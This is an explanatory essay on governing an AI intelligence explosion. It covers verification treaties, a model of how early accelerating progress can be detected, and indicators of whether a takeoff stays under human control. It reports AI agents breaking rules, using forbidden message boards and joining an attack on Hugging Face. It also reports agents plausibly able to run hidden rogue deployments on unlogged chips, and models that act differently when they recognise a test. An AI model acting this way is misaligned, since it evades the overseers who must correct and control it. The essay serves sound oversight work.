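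If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, then after just under four years the 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find could train anything that the full stock can train today. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to start its own intelligence explosion. Both figures can be right, because an intelligence explosion would require much better models than today's. But the estimate of more than a decade depends on algorithms improving slowly, or on keeping new ones from the hidden project.

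Plan A's openness makes it harder to keep AI advances from a hidden project. Such a project could train its model on answers from publicly available models, or copy methods that its own country's inspectors had seen in the other country. The two governments could restrict what inspectors see, but each would then find it harder to tell whether the other was obeying the rules.

Friedman's more basic objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that monitoring can show that a country has broken the agreement but can't give either country a reason to stay in it as technology, leaders and relative power change. The system would also require trust, because each side would still rely on inspectors, monitoring hardware and the other's original declaration of its chips. Friedman adds that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not yet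 exist.

The plan to destroy new chips could partly discourage countries from leaving the agreement, because a country that left would lose the computing power it had gained since signing. But it would keep any algorithms it had learned, and its leaders might doubt that the rival's switch would work, or fear that the rival would use it first. Past arms-control treaties give mixed evidence on whether such an agreement would last. The main limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last treaty expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

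Unequal growth could also make the agreement unstable. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which the American economy grows 150% a year and China's grows 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. The plan therefore confines the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that all sides can monitor, so the two countries would have to agree on the pace of economic growth as well as the pace of AI development.

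A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that a US government that believed superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous would leave it to private companies. The government could take them over, using laws such as the Defense Production Act, and win votes for doing so. A takeover might make the agreement easier to enforce, since one authority would run all of America's large AI projects, but the companies would no longer be an independent check on the government.

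### A complete halt

Other people want progress towards superintelligence to stop until someone knows how to continue safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Lifland calls Plan S, includes a draft treaty for such a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, track chips to enforce the limit, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. Countries would phase in the halt, which might last for decades.

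The ban on research addresses the weakness in Plan A, because algorithms would improve much more slowly if nobody could legally work on them. But the ban would be difficult to enforce, since a researcher can develop an idea with only a notebook, while a data centre needs a lot of power and thousands of chips. The treaty's supporters also accept that it would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry, end America's technological lead and create some risk of authoritarian power, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

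The main argument against a halt is that it could collapse after a few years and leave the world in the same race as before. Some supporters of a halt therefore want both sides to destroy many of their chips, so that a country that left the treaty would need years to rebuild before it could race.

Lifland would choose between these plans as events unfold. He would first pause AI research to gain time and convince China that America was serious, then try to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

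### The case against slowing down

Delay also has downsides. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. *Introducing Plan A* adds that dangers advanced AI might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war, continue during a delay. A pause of a few years could lead to many deaths even if nothing went wrong. This is a strong argument for making a slowdown as short as safety allows, but it assumes that faster progress would bring the cures without a disaster.

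Amodei distinguishes between slowing and stopping. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and believes that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Lifland doubts that a slowdown by the US alone would give them enough time to do so.

The time available for a slowdown depends on China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China and will be able to turn that into more AI researchers. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing down in the US would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal.

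A rough calculation supports Parrack, as long as American companies work together. If China has one unit of compute and America has nine, capping American research at 15% of the country's compute leaves 1.35 units for research. China would have 0.66 units if it put two-thirds of its compute into research, so America would still have about twice as much. But if three American companies shared the 1.35 units equally, each would have only 0.45, while China could pool all of its research compute in one project. America could therefore fall behind under the cap while still doing more AI research in total than China.

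## What evidence would tell a controlled takeoff from an uncontrolled one?

To find out whether a takeoff has begun, observers need to measure how quickly AI is improving and whether that pace keeps rising. Those measurements can't show whether people control the takeoff, so observers also need records of what happened when someone tried to inspect, correct or stop the systems. By late 2026 there was some evidence of both kinds, mostly from inside the AI companies. It suggested that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. At OpenAI, a pause in training worked, but the company ordered it only after its agents had been breaking rules for about two months.

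### Exponential and explosive growth look alike at first

Suppose AI software doubles in quality over the next 4.5 months, the pace that Chan and colleagues take as their starting point. If it keeps doubling every 4.5 months, growth is exponential. If each doubling instead takes about 76% as long as the one before, their central estimate for fully automated research, growth accelerates so quickly that the formula gives infinity at a date about 19 months away.

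| Months from now | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 15 | 10 | 54 |
| 18 | 16 | 1,900 |

After six months the two differ by only 5%, too little for any current measure of AI progress to detect reliably. After a year they differ by a factor of two, and after 18 months by a factor of more than a hundred.

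A curve that fits the past well can still be wrong about the future. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall that in 1960 three researchers fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, which did not happen.

Progress can also speed up once and then stay at the new pace. The 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index may have been a one-time speedup, since Epoch AI describes it with a single change of slope. A self-sustaining loop would keep making the slope steeper. The difference is hard to judge by eye, even on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. Todd points out that the revenue of frontier AI companies looks fairly straight on such a chart, although its growth has sped up every year since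 2024.

### How much warning could an ideal observer get?

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an observer could tell the two kinds of growth apart. They start from Chan and colleagues' equation for the quality of AI software, A, and write ε for λ − β, which is 0.39 at the central estimates. They then replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies A by 1 + h, so h is 0.01 for a 1% improvement and 1 for a doubling. Ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε, so each idea shortens the average wait for the next. An idea that doubles A reduces that wait to 76% of its previous length.

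They call this a "Good process", after I. J. Good. In the model, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only its date. If every idea is a 1% improvement, the explosion has a 90% chance of coming between 15.5 and 17.9 months from the start. If every idea is a doubling, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

These dates can shift by more than two months depending on how the model uses the published figure of 4.5 months. Li and colleagues choose a starting growth rate that would double the software in 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. Because the rate rises, the first doubling takes 3.9 months in the smooth version of the model, and the formula reaches infinity after 16.65 months. In the table above, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and infinity comes after 19 months.

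The observer in the model watches ideas arrive and has to decide between two explanations. Either the waits have the same average length throughout, or each is shorter on average than the last by a fixed proportion. Let ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h), the amount by which each idea raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. To keep the chance of a wrong answer to 5% either way, the observer needs to see about

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

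ideas, if ℓ is small. After k ideas, the two explanations disagree by kℓ about the logarithm of the rate, and the evidence from a single wait grows with the square of that disagreement. Adding up the squares over n ideas gives roughly n³ℓ²/3. This total has to reach a fixed level before the observer can be confident, so n rises in proportion to ℓ^(−2/3).

While the observer collects this evidence, the expected time left shrinks to a fraction e^(−nℓ) of its initial value. Substituting the formula for n gives about e^(−3.19 × ℓ^(1/3)), which Li and colleagues call a cube-root law. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs only four times as many ideas, and recognises the acceleration when the rate has risen by a much smaller factor. The observer therefore gets much more warning if progress comes from many small ideas than from a few big ones.

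| Size of each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the observer can tell | Pace by then | Time left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% improvement | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times as fast | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% improvement | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 4 to 12 weeks |
| Tenfold improvement | 5 | 24.9 months | 90 times | 2 to 19 days |

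The pace column follows from the paper's other figures. With doubling-sized ideas, research would reach 11 times its starting speed before even this observer could be sure it was accelerating.

No real observer could know as much as the one in the model, who sees every idea as it arrives and knows both the starting pace and exactly how much each idea would speed up the next. An observer who didn't know the starting pace might need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the observer also didn't know the strength of the acceleration, no fixed number of ideas would be enough for every case, because a weak enough acceleration looks the same as none. Checking again after every idea would also raise the rate of false alarms above the 5% allowed.

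Counting ideas is difficult too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. One could reasonably count 722, 719 or 372 ideas. However, real observers might notice an acceleration sooner than Li and colleagues' model suggests, because they can interview staff and read records of how staff use AI, which the model leaves out. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and do not forecast AI development.

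In this model, with doubling-sized ideas, the time left is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, but there is a 5% chance that it is less than 2.15 times. To have a 95% chance of being ready, an emergency plan that takes a year to carry out therefore has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The assumed doubling time is already 4.5 months, so if AI took over all AI research today and this model were right, a year-long plan would be too late to meet that standard.

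Ord argued that progress stays finite if every round of improvement takes some minimum time, so a vertical line on a chart is the wrong sign to wait for. Li and colleagues calculate that with a three-month delay between finding an improvement and using it in research, the logarithm of capability would still double about every 6.4 months at their central estimates. A system that had become 10 times as good would be 100 times as good about six months later, and 10,000 times as good about six months after that.

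### How well can anyone measure the real pace?

Observers rely on benchmarks, surveys and experiments, and all three can become less informative as AI improves. Benchmarks run out of hard questions, and their scores then can't show further progress. Anthropic gives the example of a benchmark on reproducing research results, where AI scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later.

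METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is lower when it includes other developers' models, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to the tests it uses internally. It also mentions leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new, larger class of model. If the extra size caused the jump in spring 2026, later models could return to a slower trend.

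Surveys are quicker but rely on people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew that participants in earlier research had overestimated how much AI helped them. Citing only the threefold figure would overstate how much AI has accelerated research, because respondents reported a smaller gain in the value of their work.

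A randomised experiment would normally settle this, but it needs a comparison group of people willing to work without AI, which becomes harder to find as agents become more useful. METR (2026) found that more and more developers refused to take part on those terms. It also couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

### Slower growth doesn't guarantee control

Oversight can fall behind even when progress isn't explosive. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company moves more and more of its AI workforce from improving its systems to overseeing them, just fast enough to turn an explosion into steady exponential growth. Oversight gets harder more quickly than research does. If capability and oversight both start at 1, then by the time capability reaches 100, 90% of the workforce is doing oversight, but the quality of oversight has reached only about 13.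 When capability reaches 10,000, 99% of the workforce is doing oversight, and its quality has reached 140.

The example's result depends on its assumptions. If oversight research gave better returns than capability research, oversight would pull ahead instead. No one knows how to measure the quality of oversight on a single scale, either. A company's safety budget is therefore weak evidence of control unless outsiders also know what the money achieves.

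### Signs of control

More direct evidence comes from what happens when people use the powers needed for control. The table lists six signs and what was known about each in late 2026.

| Sign | Controlled takeoff | Uncontrolled takeoff | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Someone can order one, and all the work it covers stops | Nobody can order one, or the work carries on | OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks |
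| Delay before people review agents' work | Short enough to undo mistakes | Grows as agents get faster | OpenAI's agents used forbidden message boards from May to July |
| Safety tests | Finish before a new model starts doing research | Still running after it has started | Anthropic waits 14 days, but an outside review took months |
| Predictions | Results fall within ranges published in advance | Repeated surprises | Some of each |
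| Unsanctioned action by agents | Rare, minor and found early | Frequent, serious or found by outsiders | About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| Compute | Logs explain nearly all use of the chips | A gap that nobody can explain | No public audit covers all of a company's chips |

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down a service used for training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Other research continued. Until 6 August, most of the remaining experiments with its new Astra model were meant to test safety and security improvements.

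This is good evidence that people at one company could stop an important part of its work. It doesn't show that agents would obey an order to stop, because OpenAI took away the service they ran on. New restrictions in August cut the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed by 59% in a week, but other models took over about 85% of the freed computing. The percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2%. A pause that covers one model can leave the overall pace almost unchanged if the company has other useful work for the chips.

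People at OpenAI also have more and more to review. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Even if staff spent all their time checking agents' work, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour an agent worked. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. If that share fell, it could be because agents needed less help or because people were paying less attention, and it would be hard to tell which without a record of the mistakes people missed.

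Outside reviews are even slower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. An early warning that takes 16 weeks to confirm is of limited use if the pace of research has doubled.

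People who understand a system should be able to predict roughly what its next version will do. In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it says it met that goal. This is a weak test of prediction because OpenAI chose the measure itself and companies work towards their own targets. Anthropic did worse when it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the boost it had observed. A few months later, METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, so either the boost had grown enormously or, as Redwood Research had argued, the estimate was wrong. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be more informative if the company published in advance how it will judge success.

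Before the Hugging Face incident, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

Such a group would have to use someone's chips, so unexplained computing would be an important warning sign. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and its logs show use of 2.35 million. The missing 2% could run about 2,000 chips all day, enough for 2,000 to 10,000 frontier agents at one to five per chip. The gap could also come from faulty records. OpenAI says its figures for the use of coding agents cover most of it but not all.

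### Signs that can mislead

A low number of reported incidents may mean that agents behave well or that nobody notices when they don't. If monitors catch half of all attempts to sabotage research and report ten in a year, there were probably about 20. If they report five the next year but now catch only a tenth, there were probably about 50, so reports halved while attempts more than doubled. Conversely, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July, so it may report more incidents even if its agents behave better.

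Companies can estimate how much their monitors catch by telling an AI to sabotage a test project and counting how often the monitors detect it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend such trials but note that the trials don't show how often an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to.

Good results in safety tests can mislead because leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model could then pass every test and still misbehave in ordinary use. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar tasks in ordinary use. If it cheats in 1% of tests but 3% of those tasks, the tests are probably too easy to recognise.

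A growing research staff doesn't prove that people are still in charge. Until AI can do all the research, it may make the remaining human work more valuable, so companies could hire more researchers right up to full automation. Staff who worry about their reputation may also understate how much they let AI decide.

Indicators are more useful together. More AI involvement in major decisions could be harmless if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. But if faults in the AI's work are increasing at the same time, the combination is a serious warning.

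### What could companies report?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators. Several are already at least partly public.

| Indicator | What it could show | Public in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | How close AI is to doing the research | Widely |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the results | A few studies |
| Trials with an AI told to sabotage research | How much the monitors catch | Little |
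| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight the AI needs | Results from several companies |
| Compute needed for a fixed result | Pace of software progress | Outside estimates |
| Staff surveys | Where AI saves time | Some results |
| AI's part in major decisions | How much depends on AI's judgement | Little |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they now mostly direct and check AI | Little |
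| Faults in AI's work, and when people found them | Whether review is working | Success rates from OpenAI |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Some major incidents |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Whether AI is replacing people | Rough headcounts |
| How a company divides its compute | Whether agents are getting a larger share | Partial figures and outside estimates |
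| Compute's share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing staff | Some companies' compute costs |
| What AI may do without approval | How much freedom agents have | Little |

The gaps are mostly in the indicators that concern control. Chan and colleagues think companies could easily start with three of these: AI's part in major decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what AI may do without approval. They accept that some figures would reveal business secrets, and suggest that companies could report those confidentially to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals. They also want companies to track safety research and capability research separately. If AI doubled the speed of capability research but barely helped safety research, an average of the two would hide the difference.

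Companies can also track the wrong event. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report because its argument left out the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that issued a warning only at full automation could miss most of the acceleration.

The September paper on intelligence explosions, which shares its lead author with *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommends that governments require and standardise such reporting. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, because better estimates of r depend on those figures. They suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

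Current rules require much less. METR's guide for staff at AI companies covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. Chan and colleagues found the Californian, New York and European rules inadequate, and these don't clearly require companies to report regular figures on any of the 14 indicators. OpenAI says the law should require companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI in public, and has promised to keep publishing its own figures in the meantime. Without such a law, a company could stop publishing when its figures became alarming.
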